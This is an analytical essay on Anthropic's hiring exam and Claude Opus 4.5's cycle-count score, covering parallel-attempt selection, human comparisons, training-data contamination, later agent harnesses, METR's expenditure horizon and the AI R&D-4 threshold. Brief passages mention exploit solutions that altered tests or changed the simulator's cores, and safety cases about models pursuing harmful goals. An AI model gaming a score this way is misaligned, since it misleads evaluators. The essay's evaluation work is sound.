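Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but later attempts may have built on earlier ones. In the November footnote, Anthropic writes that the method "aggregates" tries as well as selecting among them, which could suggest this. Dmytro's loop does build on earlier attempts, by repeatedly picking one of its existing programs and asking a model to change it. Scores in Anthropic's harness also kept improving over 11.5 hours, which would be easier to explain if the harness passed good programs to later attempts. In that case, the gains could be larger than the table implies, because each new attempt would start from a better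 program.

### What Anthropic has not disclosed

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the result came from selection, because the company has published very little about the harness:

- **The number of attempts:** It could have been four or several hundred.
- **The selection rule:** The simulator's cycle count is the obvious choice, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed it.
- **The total compute and cost:** The two-hour limit applies to elapsed time. If 16 copies of the model each work for two hours, they do 32 hours of work between them.
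- **Whether the harness had a target:** Hume had already seen that a number could get the model past the memory limit. If the instructions in the harness included one, the 1,579 is also a score with a hint.

The last of these seems the most important, because a model that gets past the limit given enough attempts is more impressive than one that must first know that it's possible.

The documents Anthropic published at launch don't fill these gaps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, the company's report on the model's abilities and risks, has 19 sections on individual capability tests but none on the hiring exam, though it does cover a separate task on writing kernels. In a general note on methods at the end of the announcement, Anthropic says it averaged its evaluations over five independent trials. That can't describe the exam score, because Anthropic selected among attempts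 on the exam instead of averaging them.

The cost may well have been modest. At launch, Opus 4.5 cost $25 per million output tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). As an invented example, 16 attempts that each produced a million tokens would have cost $400 at that price, plus the charge for the text the model read. For comparison, Dmytro's whole run with Gemini 3 Pro cost $9, though it never got past the memory limit.

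### Two accounts of the tie with the best candidate

Anthropic's two descriptions of how Opus 4.5 did in Claude Code don't obviously agree. In the November footnote, Anthropic wrote that "without a time limit" the model had matched the best-ever human candidate. In January, Hume wrote that after two hours, the model had matched the best human score for that time. Hume added that the fastest human solution ever submitted was substantially better than anything Claude had achieved, even with extensive test-time compute.

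If "best-ever human candidate" in the footnote means the person with the fastest solution regardless of time spent, the two accounts contradict each other. A model that had matched this person in November couldn't be far behind them in January, after Anthropic had improved the harness.

The simplest way to reconcile the two accounts is to read "best-ever" as the best within two hours. The sentence before the footnote is about the two-hour limit, and the candidates all took the exam under it. "Without a time limit" would then mean only that nobody had set the Claude Code session to end at a particular time. It happened to match the best candidate after about two hours. Both accounts could then accurately describe the same session, although the footnote is badly worded.

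They may also describe different sessions. Perhaps Opus 4.5 needed more than two hours to match the best candidate in one session, and less time in another with Hume's hint. This fits the footnote's wording better, since there would be little reason to mention the lack of a time limit if the model had finished within two hours. It would also mean that a single session of Opus 4.5 without a hint was slower than the best candidate.

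The third and least likely possibility is that the model had matched the best human solution of any kind by November, and someone then submitted a much better one. In the Hacker News thread, abra0 recalls spending a week of evenings on the exam while interviewing and reaching 1,112 cycles, mostly by hand, before Opus 4.5 existed. This is one person's recollection, but if it's right, people were already far ahead of the 1,487 cycles that Anthropic gives as Claude's best score at launch.

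The press's only source was the footnote. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is here* kept its condition about time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds* dropped the condition and reported that without parallel compute the model "only" tied the strongest human performance. The Decoder's version is roughly right if the footnote describes Hume's session, though it omits a hint that Anthropic hadn't yet mentioned. If the footnote describes a longer session, the article made the model look faster than it was.

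Neither account includes a single, unaided attempt that beat the best candidate within two hours. One of the parallel attempts in the harness may have done so by finding the trick without a target, but Anthropic would need to publish the individual scores and the instructions to settle this.

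## Was the comparison with human candidates fair?

Anthropic has published even less about the human candidates than about the harness. It hasn't said how many took the two-hour version, how their scores varied or exactly what the best of them scored. The details it has disclosed make the comparison fairer than critics assumed in some ways and less fair in others.

### Who were the candidates?

The figure of over 1,000 candidates covers every version of the exam, and most of those candidates probably took the four-hour version. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Keeps Passing Its Own Company's Job Interview* gives the figure shortly before describing how Opus 4.5 matched the best human scores, so a reader could easily conclude that the model was compared with all of them.

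"Any human candidate ever" probably means the best of a few hundred people. Hume writes that about 1,000 people completed the exam in its first year and a half, or about 55 a month. The two-hour version was in use for at most six months before the November announcement. At the same rate, about 330 people would have taken it, and the real number could easily be half that.

That is still a demanding standard. Anthropic pooled the model's attempts while each person had only one, but the human score is also a maximum, so it reflects the top scorer's luck as well as skill. If people's scores followed a bell curve, the best of 200 would be about 2.7 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.8 for the best of 16 attempts by a model. People's scores also probably vary more than repeated attempts by one model.

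However, the pool is missing some experienced engineers because they don't do unpaid tests. In the Hacker News thread myahio started, heavyset_go describes offering to do take-home tests only at an hourly rate, and whateveract argues that a four-hour test puts off people with young children. A job this well paid presumably attracts many strong applicants anyway, but people who already have good jobs have less reason to spend an evening on the test.

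The comparison was also with applicants rather than Anthropic's own performance engineers. Anthropic hasn't published staff scores on the two-hour version. On the replacement test, one of Hume's most capable colleagues scored higher than any candidate had by then. Although this is one person on a different exam, it suggests that the best applicant is a poor stand-in for the best engineer.

### The best candidate used Claude

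According to Hume, the person who set the two-hour record relied heavily on Claude 4 and steered it. So the comparison was between the model and a person using an AI.

Candidates were allowed to use AI, which in one way makes the result more impressive. Anyone who worked better without AI could choose not to use it, so allowing it is very unlikely to have lowered the top score. If Opus 4.5 beat the best candidate when AI was allowed, it would almost certainly have beaten the best of the same applicants if AI had been banned.

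The record doesn't measure human ability alone, because part of the score was Claude's work. The comparison was therefore partly between two generations of Claude. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the best unaided candidate's score, or how far Opus 4.5 exceeded it.

The published scores give some idea of what the best candidate contributed. Opus 4 alone reached 2,164 cycles after many hours in Anthropic's harness. The best candidate, working with a Claude 4 model for only two hours, reached about 1,790. The candidate seems to have supplied something the model lacked, most likely the idea for getting past the memory limit.

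The candidates had an older model to work with, because all the human scores date from before the release of Opus 4.5. If a good engineer could improve on Claude 4 by more than 350 cycles, a person using Opus 4.5 might also have beaten Opus 4.5 alone. Hume doubted this, arguing that Claude works so fast that people trying to steer it would probably always understand its changes only after it had made them, and might do best just to watch. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but Hume has watched both people and models do the exam.

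Hume gave the model a hint, so both results in the Claude Code tie came from a person and a model working together, though Hume contributed much less than the candidate did.

### Two hours for a person and two hours for a model

People typically spend half of the two hours understanding the problem before they start optimizing. Commenters in the Hacker News thread had similar experiences with the public version. One of them, tayo42, needed half an hour to read the code and get a vector instruction working, and expected to spend another hour on the implementation, which would leave 30 minutes for anything clever. Another, sureglymop, would have spent the whole two hours reading and sketching ideas.

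A model can read the same files in moments, so it has nearly the full two hours for optimizing, about twice as long as a person. The time limit therefore affects who wins. If a person needs an hour to read the files, doubling the limit to four hours would triple the person's time for optimizing but only double the model's. Hume shortened the exam because of scheduling problems, but the change also helped Claude.

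Whether Claude's faster reading made the comparison unfair depends on what the comparison is for. Quick reading is a real advantage to an employer who wants a faster program within a few hours and doesn't care why a person was slow. But a test in which people spend half their time getting oriented is a poor way to find out who understands optimization better.

A short limit also discourages people from taking risks. In the Hacker News thread, jackblemming argued that nobody can risk being creative in two hours, because standard techniques are much safer. An applicant who spends 40 minutes on an idea that fails has probably lost the job, whereas a harness that runs several attempts can still do well if most of them fail.

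Candidates may also have had goals besides reducing the cycle count, which is the only measure used in the published comparison. According to saagarjha, who did the assignment and remembers a four-hour limit, Anthropic read candidates' code and explicitly graded creativity. Candidates who expected a future colleague to read their code may have spent time making it clear. However, saagarjha's account is one person's recollection, and Anthropic may have graded the two-hour version differently.

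### Objections from outside Anthropic

The day after the launch, Ben Dickson objected in TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) that judging language models by tests designed for people can be misleading. Dickson doesn't develop the point there, but the usual argument is that a test for people samples their abilities, and employers infer the rest. Someone who can speed up an unfamiliar program in two hours can very likely also find a bug, explain a design and remember what happened last week. A model that can do the first might not be able to do the others.

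The best reply to this objection is that the exam is closer to a sample of the work than to an aptitude test. Opus 4.5 showed directly that it can write fast code for a simulated accelerator, so the objection applies only to broader conclusions, such as that the model is a better engineer than the applicants.

There is some evidence that a large difference in exam scores can make little difference in everyday work. When languid-photic gave Opus 4.5 and the older Sonnet 4.5 one try each at the public version of the exam, Opus 4.5's solution took 4,973 cycles and Sonnet 4.5's took 21,054, about four times as many. Simon Willison, a developer with early access to Opus 4.5, used it for a large reorganisation of a software project and credits it with most of the work on 39 files over two days. According to TechTalks, however, Willison was hardly less productive after switching back to Sonnet 4.5.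 These are two anecdotes about different tasks, but they are what one would expect if Dickson is right.

Another objection is that Anthropic wrote the exam, ran the model and graded the result, and nobody else could see the test at the time. The Hacker News participant who suspected the model of loading stored answers, measurablefunc, complained on 21 January 2026 that the company had provided no evidence to the contrary in what looked to them like corporate advertising. Another participant, fc417fc802, thought it absurd to suppose that Anthropic would run the task for hours and never look at the solution.

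Stored answers would also have given a far lower score than 1,579. NightBlossom, who argued in the same thread for computing the answers in advance, reported 41 cycles. Anthropic had little reason to want this result, because it made the exam useless for hiring and forced Hume to write a new one. In January, Anthropic volunteered several facts that weakened its claim, including the hint and the best candidate's use of Claude.

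I find these replies fairly persuasive about Anthropic's honesty, but they don't replace the evidence measurablefunc asked for. Anthropic could supply most of it by publishing the winning program so that anyone could run it.

Some engineers found the result unsurprising. In the same thread, light_hue_1 pointed out that compilers have been better than most programmers at producing low-level code for half a century. NitpickLawyer added that a model with quick feedback and easy verification can keep trying until something works. Both points are right, but this chip had no compiler, so a model had to work out the program or write a compiler itself. Quick feedback is also a normal part of performance engineering, so providing it doesn't favour models unfairly, though it does make the result a poor guide to work where feedback is slow.

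### What the press left out

VentureBeat opened by reporting that the model had outscored every job candidate in Anthropic's history, and explained the parallel attempts later in the article. Business Insider, in a headline reproduced in Briefly's *Anthropic has a 2-hour engineering take-home test*, also reported that the model beat "every human who took it". By contrast, DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* mentioned the parallel computation in the same sentence as the result.

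Leaving the method for the body of an article seems defensible, since headlines have to be short and the score did come within two hours. Anthropic also made the method easy to omit by putting it in a footnote. According to Briefly's *With new Opus 4.5 model, Anthropic's Claude could remain the best AI*, Anthropic's product lead, Scott White, also gave Fast Company the short version, saying that the model had scored higher than any human on the assignment.

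The more serious omission was in Anthropic's announcement and wasn't the journalists' fault. "Every human who took it" suggests people working alone, and nothing in the announcement corrected that impression. Readers first learned from Hume's account, two months later, that the record-holder had used Claude.

### Could the model have seen the exam before?

A model can score well on a test because its training data included the test or answers to it. Researchers call this contamination. An unpublished exam is less likely to have this problem than a public benchmark, but this one had been in use for almost two years and could have leaked in several ways.

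The most obvious way the exam could have entered the training data is through the candidates. Many of them worked on it with AI tools, probably including Claude. According to the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic trained the model partly on data from Claude users who had agreed to this. A candidate who had opted in and pasted the exam into a chat could have put both the problem and a partial solution into the training data. Candidates may also have posted solutions online. The public web data runs only to May 2025, before the two-hour version existed, but the four-hour version had the same basic task and was already more than a year old.

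The other possible source is Anthropic itself. The training data included material generated inside the company, which was also running its models on this exam as an internal benchmark. There's no evidence that Anthropic trained on the exam or on those runs. Even if it didn't, repeatedly checking its models on the exam may have led it to favour training methods that happened to suit the exam.

Anthropic describes three ways of removing test material from training data:

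- **Exact matches:** It removes documents that contain at least five question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. This works for multiple-choice tests, but an exam with one long task has no such pairs.
- **Approximate matches:** It compares every sequence of 20 tokens in a document with those in the test, and drops the document if more than 40% overlap. This should catch a copy of the exam's files. It could easily miss a long chat that quotes only parts of them, or a solution that a candidate has largely rewritten.
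- **Canary strings:** Some test designers include a distinctive string of characters so that developers can find and exclude any document containing it. Anthropic hasn't said whether the exam had one.

All of these require Anthropic to have put the exam on its list of tests to filter, and the system card doesn't discuss the exam. Anthropic also searched the training data by hand, but only for the benchmarks it reports in the card.

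The company calls this work "an imperfect science", and gives an example of it failing. One question from AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, asks for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The model mistakenly arrived at 27,903/32,768, which would make the sum 60,671, but it answered 237, which is correct. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation, and found that reworded questions, official solutions and model-written answers had all remained after filtering. It also had to correct the card's account of which parts of another benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, it had trained on, though the reported scores came from a separate set of problems.

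Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, presumes in *Claude Opus 4.5 is the best model available* that other tests have similar problems. The review doesn't mention the hiring exam, but there is no obvious reason to exempt it.

### Is memorisation a likely explanation?

The best-known evidence against memorisation is that Opus 4.5 got stuck at the memory limit in Hume's session, but this only suggests that it didn't remember a fast solution. Most people stop at that limit too, so most leaked solutions would also stop there, and a model that had memorised them would behave in much the same way.

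There is stronger evidence against memorization. When outsiders ran Opus 4.5 on the public version, it reached 4,973 cycles in one run and 3,433 in another. HarHarVeryFunny, who tried the exam by hand, found that switching to vector instructions alone gets a program to about 4,900. A model that remembered a good solution should have done much better than that. In Anthropic's harness, the cycle count also kept falling as the model got more time, which looks more like searching than remembering.

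Models from other companies have also done well. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex reached 1,526 cycles on the public exam, slightly better than Opus 4.5's two-hour score, and OpenAI presumably had no access to Anthropic's internal data. The comparison isn't exact, because that run had a target and no time limit like the one for human candidates. But it shows that a model can reach such scores without training on Anthropic's private material.

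Hume's attempts to replace the exam provide evidence on both sides. Opus 4.5 solved a newly written optimization problem that it can't have seen, and found a shortcut that Hume hadn't thought of. It failed on a puzzle with a deliberately strange instruction set. Hume attributes this to the training data, since many engineers have written about problems like the first one, while the second was unlike anything in the data. So the model does seem to rely heavily on experience with similar problems, but people do too, and that is different from having memorised the exam.

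I think it's unlikely that Opus 4.5 was reproducing a finished solution. It may well have been familiar with parts of the exam, such as the simulator or the usual first steps, but that probably wouldn't have helped much, since it reads the files quickly anyway and didn't get stuck on the early optimizations. A leaked description of the trick for getting past the memory limit would have helped more, because the model would have needed to remember it in only one attempt in the harness.

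### What publishing the exam made possible

Before January 2026, outsiders couldn't tell what kind of problem the exam posed. Now anyone can read the task, judge how hard it is, and confirm that scores like Anthropic's are achievable. They can also run Opus 4.5 and its rivals on it, and such runs provide some of the best evidence about memorisation. A research group could also give the exam to engineers under a two-hour limit, with and without AI.

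People outside Anthropic still can't check the original comparison. Anthropic hasn't released the faster code that candidates on the two-hour version started from, the programs behind its six scores, or any data on human scores beyond the approximate best. They also can't search the model's training data for the exam.

Publication also made the exam less useful for testing later models. Its code and many people's solutions are now online, so the training data of models developed since then may include a full explanation of how to get past the memory limit. A very low score from one of these models is therefore weaker evidence of skill than the same score would have been in November 2025.

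## Do people still win when given more time?

In January 2026, Anthropic said that people still won when given more time. According to Hume, the fastest human solution was still substantially better than Claude's best score, 1,363 cycles. Anthropic hasn't published the human score. In its notes for the public version, it lists the score as three question marks and says it won't reveal the size of the gap.

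Models have since reached 960 cycles, so people working without AI have probably lost that lead. Nobody outside Anthropic can be certain, because the company still hasn't published the human record.

### The open challenge

Hume released the exam partly to find recruits. Anyone who got below 1,487 cycles, Claude's best score when Opus 4.5 launched, could send Anthropic their code and a résumé, no matter how long they had spent on the exam. Anthropic was especially interested in solutions close to the best it had seen, and warned that newer models might change what impressed it. The lowest scores on the first day came from altered tests, but real solutions soon got below 1,487 cycles.

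The 1,218-cycle program in *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* dates from 9 February 2026. The write-up doesn't mention how long the work took or whether AI helped. According to Baidya, the programmer George Hotz reached 1,340 cycles by extending tinygrad, a general-purpose framework for running neural networks on many kinds of chip, to produce instructions for Anthropic's simulated chip. Hotz described his backend, the part of a compiler that targets one particular chip, as "fairly generic". He then offered an interview at his company to anyone who could beat that score with code good enough to include in tinygrad.

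The lowest score that anyone describes as mostly their own work is 1,112, from the former candidate who spent a week of evenings on the exam. It isn't clear which version they took. If it was the four-hour version, the score isn't directly comparable, because that version used a different chip.

Many people needed a lot of effort just to get near the target. *Optimizing Anthropic's VLIW SIMD Assignment* describes an attempt that was meant to take an hour but took four days and finished at 1,524 cycles, 37 above the target.

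*Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge* describes how one person and several AI tools divided the work. The solver had never encountered a VLIW chip, so they learned by asking chatbots questions, and wrote the code by hand. This worked well at first, but the chatbots made more mistakes as the program got faster, and progress stopped at around 2,700 cycles. The solver then gave the problem to Claude Code with little guidance, and it also got stuck there.

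Progress resumed when the solver worked out a better design and told Claude Code to build it. The design staggered the groups of inputs, avoided loads on the top three levels of the tree and moved some vector work to the scalar units. The new program took 1,514 cycles. Claude Code had chosen a poor batch size, and correcting that one line brought the count down to 1,474. In this case the person supplied the main ideas and the model wrote most of the final code. The best candidate on the two-hour version seems to have worked with Claude 4 in roughly the same way.

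### How later models did

By March 2026, a model could get below the threshold with almost no ideas from people. *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test* describes giving OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the exam and a file of instructions for running experiments unattended. In a single session, the model reached 1,523 cycles in about two hours. To reach 1,579 cycles in the same time, Opus 4.5 had needed a harness that selected among several attempts.

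GPT-5.4 continued to 1,347 cycles and then made no progress for about an hour. Claude Opus 4.6 took over, quickly reduced the count to 1,280, and then got stuck for another hour. The person running the experiment wrote only about five short messages. Some of them told GPT-5.4 to keep going, because it kept stopping early despite an instruction to continue until it got below 1,000. Opus 4.5 had also stopped too soon in Hume's session, but here a second model found improvements the first had missed.

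Research groups then began using the exam to test harnesses for long searches. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) let Opus 4.6 decide which earlier programs to revisit and when to test a new one. Periodic reminders prompted it to write notes and change direction if it had stopped improving. One agent, alone and without internet access, reached 1,350 cycles after 56 evaluations. Four agents with a shared folder of notes, tools and past programs reached 1,103 cycles after 596 evaluations. The same model reached only 2,740 cycles in OpenEvolve, a more rigid system that chooses which earlier programs to show the model.

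*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela et al., 2026) reports the lowest score in a research paper so far. Its system keeps every idea and program in a database that the agent can search. When the agent stalls, or rereading its history becomes too expensive, the system ends the session and starts a new agent with an empty context and the same database. With Claude Opus 5 on a low reasoning setting, it reached 1,016 cycles for $25 and 960 for $100.

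The investment firm Paradigm, which hosts a public leaderboard for the exam, has also published several reference runs by models. In the table below, "one prompt" means that nobody intervened after the model started.

| Cycles | Model | Set-up | Time or budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,990 | GLM 5.2 | One prompt (Paradigm) | 3 hours |
| 1,404 | GLM 5.2 | Repeated improvement (Paradigm) | 48 hours |
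| 1,378 | Claude Opus 4.8 | One prompt (Paradigm) | 3 hours |
| 1,138 | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 | *Harnessing Agentic Evolution*, best of three runs | 100 rounds |
| 1,103 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Four agents (Qu and colleagues) | 596 evaluations |
| 999 | Claude Fable 5 | One prompt (Paradigm) | 4 hours |
| 960 | Claude Opus 5 | Searchable database (Farahbakhsh and colleagues) | $100 |

Fable 5's result is the most striking because the model used no specialised search system and had no human help after the first prompt. Its score is 364 cycles better than the best Anthropic reported for Opus 4.5, which took many hours in a harness.

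The table is a poor ranking of the models, though, because the set-up makes such a large difference. Four copies of Opus 4.6 working together for longer beat the newer Opus 4.8 by 275 cycles. GPT-5.2 reached 2,124 cycles as an ordinary coding agent, but only about 38,500, a 3.84-fold speedup, in Dmytro's run of OpenEvolve. Farahbakhsh and colleagues tested Opus 5 in five systems with the same $118 budget, and the scores ranged from 960 to 1,174. They built the winning system themselves, so the comparison may favor it. For example, CORAL reached only 1,148 in their test, worse than Qu and colleagues got from an older model with more agents.

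### How the leaderboard works

Paradigm's leaderboard began as a community project and has no connection with Anthropic. By October 2026, Paradigm counted 650 players and 11,757 runs. Paradigm tests each program on nine new sets of random numbers and records the worst cycle count, so doing well on one set by chance doesn't improve a program's score.

The submitted Python can't tamper with the simulator either. It runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, where it only generates the instructions for the chip. Paradigm's own code then checks and runs those instructions. This blocks the trick of changing the number of cores, and Paradigm also rejects solutions that exploit the scoring system in other ways.

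A high place in the rankings is still weak evidence of what people can do, because an entry could be the work of a person, an agent or both. Paradigm's *API* page explains how an AI agent can submit programs on a user's behalf, and the site credits the result to the user. The rules also allow one submission a minute, which suits an agent better than someone working by hand.

### Does the January statement still hold?

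Anthropic's statement was about the models it had in January, and nothing published since suggests it was wrong. Whether it's still true depends on the best human score, which is secret. To beat Opus 5's 960 cycles, the best human solution would have to take at least 30% fewer cycles than Claude's earlier 1,363. "Substantially better" could mean that, but it would also describe the former candidate's 1,112, which is 18% fewer.

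A score of 960 is hard to reach because it allows only about 14 pieces of arithmetic per node visit, and the straightforward method needs 16. A person could do it, but would have to find several ways to reduce the arithmetic and then pack the rest almost perfectly. In *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, written in February 2026, only weeks after the exam's release, Cawley assured readers that a program of under 1,000 cycles was possible, but didn't say who had written one or whether AI had helped.

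There are two reasons to be careful with the models' best scores. First, they come from single runs, and Paradigm warns that other people may not be able to reproduce its figures. Second, Opus 5's training data may have included published solutions, although Farahbakhsh and colleagues didn't let it search the web.

This has happened. METR gave Opus 4.7 an old record from a public contest for speeding up the training of a small language model, and the model wrote that it would apply known improvements from the contest. METR had to start from a much more recent record to get results it trusted.

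Opus 4.6's score of 1,103 is therefore probably better evidence than the lower scores. According to METR, Opus 4.7's training data ends in January 2026, the month Anthropic published the exam. Opus 4.6 is older, so its training data probably includes few public solutions, and it had no internet access during the test. Its training data could still include leaked solutions to earlier versions, but its score is slightly better than 1,112 and much better than 1,218.

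By April 2026, a group of agents had matched or beaten the best scores people had publicly described. Qu and colleagues call their result a new record, measured against what they describe as the best known score of 1,363 cycles. Their comparison leaves out faster programs that people had already published, as well as Anthropic's undisclosed one.

Someone with unlimited time could also let Opus 5 run, study the program it produces, and look for ways to make it faster. At worst, they would match the model's score. Nobody has published a controlled test of whether an expert could improve on that score by much, though this is a more interesting question for Anthropic than whether an unaided person could win.

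### Why agents start fast and then slow down

The January result fits a general pattern in which agents make quick progress and then level off, while people start slowly and keep improving. METR measured this in 2024 with *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues), a set of seven machine learning tasks, such as speeding up a kernel and fine-tuning a small language model to answer questions. Each participant got a working starting solution, a machine with one to six powerful GPUs, and a way to check their score. The researchers collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts and compared them with attempts by agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview.

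| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

The 32-hour result for people is the best of four eight-hour attempts, each by a different expert. The agents could also divide their time among several attempts. This part of the result therefore shows that picking the best of several experts helped more than picking the best of several agent runs, but it doesn't show what one expert would achieve in 32 hours.

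The agents' early lead came from speed. They submitted new solutions more than ten times as often as people did, and although most scored close to zero, a few were very good. On the kernel task, both models found better solutions than any of the nine experts who had tried it. This suggests the hiring exam is a kind of problem that was unusually favourable to AI even in 2024.

The later runs on the exam show why agents level off, and that they don't always have to. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that an agent becomes anchored to its earlier reasoning, so it keeps trying variations on an idea that has stopped working. Across their experiments, a stalled agent was more likely to improve its program if it restarted with an empty context. Some of the plateau therefore comes from how people run the models, and a better harness can remove that part. The problem itself also contributes. Opus 5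 saved only 56 cycles when its budget rose from $25 to $100, and gained nothing from another $18. At around 14 arithmetic operations per visit, there may be little left to save, and a person would also find progress slow from there.

### The expenditure horizon

Comparing people and agents by time leaves out what their work costs. An hour of work by four agents costs more than an hour by one, and some experiments need expensive GPUs. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure that accounts for cost, the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a person would improve a program by the same amount. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

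On a graph of improvement against money spent, the line for people rises steadily, because each extra day of work adds about as much progress as the last. The agent's line rises steeply and then becomes almost flat. The line for people starts out below the agent's and eventually crosses it at a point called the expenditure horizon. In the invented example below, a person needs $2,500 for each 1% of improvement.

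| Budget | Improvement by a person | Improvement by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| $1,000 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| $10,000 | 4.0% | 1.3% |

The agent's expenditure horizon here is $3,000. An employer with $10,000 would not gain 10% by running the agent ten times at $1,000 each. METR's explanation is that agents may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement, so the first run finds most of those and the other nine mostly find them again. A person is slower but can also find the harder improvements.

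METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest in which participants train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their improvements had taken about 140 hours and saved 9.8% in total. Their estimates, together with those from a language model that read the contest's code, suggested about 16 hours of work per 1% saved. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

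It then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve a record from March 2026. Claude Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon was $3,300, and GPT-5.5's was $2,300. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress, and their apparent gains were random variation in the timings. The best agent improved the record by only about 1.5%, and the contest's maintainer judged some of the changes too fragile to keep.

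These figures depend heavily on how much human work costs. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400 if a 1% improvement took $10,000 of human effort instead of $2,500, but only $120 if it took $1,000. Most of the agents' spending went on GPU time for experiments, which METR thinks they used inefficiently. The exam has no such expense, since its simulator runs on an ordinary computer.

On the exam, the agent's line is now very steep. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, the $25 that took Opus 5 to 1,016 cycles would pay an engineer for ten minutes, probably too little time to finish reading the problem. The $100 that took it to 960 would pay for 40 minutes. If the holder of Anthropic's secret record got below 960, the two lines cross at whatever that person's time was worth, perhaps a few thousand dollars. If not, no known human result reaches the agent's line at any price, and the exam gives no expenditure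 horizon for Opus 5.

METR expects its measure to break down in this way wherever agents' returns no longer diminish faster than people's. The exam isn't well suited to testing this, because METR recommends using problems that agents have done little work on and whose later solutions the model hasn't learned. The exam has met neither condition since January 2026.

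## What limits did Anthropic itself acknowledge?

In its announcement, Anthropic said the exam tests technical ability and judgment under time pressure. It said the exam doesn't cover other important skills, including collaboration, communication, and the instincts that engineers develop over years. Even so, it wrote that the result "raises questions about how AI will change engineering as a profession".

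This caveat describes a limit of the exam, so Opus 4.5 could still be good at things the exam leaves out. Parts of the announcement suggest that it was. For example, Anthropic's testers reported that the model handled ambiguity and weighed tradeoffs without close guidance.

The system card is more informative, because in it Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.5 could replace one of its junior researchers. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't, even though the model had passed most of the tests meant to answer that question.

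### The AI R&D-4 threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) lists abilities that would make a model dangerous without stronger safeguards. One of them, AI R&D-4, is the ability to do the whole job of a junior, "remote-only" researcher at Anthropic. The concern is that models doing AI research by themselves could speed up progress so much that safety testing can't keep up. A remote-only researcher doesn't do work that requires being in the building, but still has to talk to colleagues and keep a project going for weeks.

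A model that crosses this threshold needs security good enough to stop most attackers from stealing it, which Opus 4.5 already had. It also needs a written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks from the model pursuing harmful goals of its own to an acceptable level. Crossing the threshold would therefore have required Anthropic to write that case, but not necessarily to cancel the launch. Anthropic didn't write a full case for Opus 4.5, but said it could make one at least as strong as its case for Opus 4. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he would have preferred that Anthropic write the full case.

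If Anthropic can't show that a model is below a threshold, its policy is to act as though the model has crossed it.

Anthropic had mostly relied on what it calls rule-out tests. If a model fails tasks that a junior researcher could do, it can't replace that researcher, but passing them doesn't show that it can.

### How Opus 4.5 did on the tests

The table shows the main results from the system card. The last column gives Anthropic's estimate of how long a person would need to reach the threshold, or a different score if the table lists one.

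| Test | Opus 4.5 | Threshold | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel | 252× | 100× | 8 hours for 200× |
| Speed up code that trains a small language model | 16.5× | 4× | 4–8 hours |
| Train a four-legged robot (two variants) | 19.5 and 19.2 | 12 | 4 hours |
| Write software that helps a weaker model with a text-based task | 0.975 | 0.9 | 8 hours |
| Forecast a time series, easy variant (lower is better) | 5.66 | 5.8 | 4 hours |
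| Forecast a time series, hard variant (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.3 | Not given |
| Write a compiler, basic tests | 93.7% | 90% | Not given |
| Write a compiler, complex tests | 69.4% | 90% | 40 hours |
| Second research suite | 0.604 | 0.6 | Not given |
| Hard SWE-bench problems | 21 of 45 | More than half | Over 1 hour each |

Several of these results are the best of multiple runs. On the hiring exam, choosing the best attempt strengthened Anthropic's claim about its model, but here it is the cautious choice because the company was trying to show that the model wasn't too capable. It does make some results look more reliable than they were. The average run also beat the threshold on the kernel task, but not on the text-based task.

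Progress had been fast. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published two months earlier, reports a best kernel speedup of 108× and an average speedup of 5.5× on the training code. But Opus 4.5 missed the threshold on the hard forecasting problem, which Sonnet 4.5 had narrowly met with an error of 5.30. This doesn't fit Anthropic's description of marked improvements across all the tasks in that group.

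In the compiler test, the model has to build a working compiler for an unusual programming language from a specification and a set of test cases, without any examples to copy. Of the tasks with an estimate of human effort, only this one would take a person a full working week, and Opus 4.5 fell well short on it.

The second research suite is the closest to a researcher's job. Anthropic built it from training materials for alignment research, which is work on making AI systems behave as intended, and from scaled-down versions of its researchers' past projects. The score is a weighted average that favors better-designed tasks and those that cover important skills. Anthropic set the threshold at 0.6 because it was confident that any lower score would rule out AI R&D-4. Opus 4.5 beat the threshold by 0.004, hardly a meaningful margin, but Anthropic could no longer use the suite to rule out AI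 R&D-4.

Oddly, Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the SWE-bench threshold while passing most of the tests for AI R&D-4, the harder capability threshold. SWE-bench is a test for an easier milestone, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Under the policy, Anthropic can rule out AI R&D-4 by showing that a model hasn't reached this milestone. It didn't rely on this for Opus 4.5, and had already said in September that its models had arguably reached the milestone. That seems right, but it also suggests that the thresholds were rough guesses about which scores would matter.

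### Did the kernel task come from the hiring exam?

Anthropic doesn't say whether the task is the hiring exam. It describes the task only as "a performance engineering kernel optimization challenge", which would also fit the exam.

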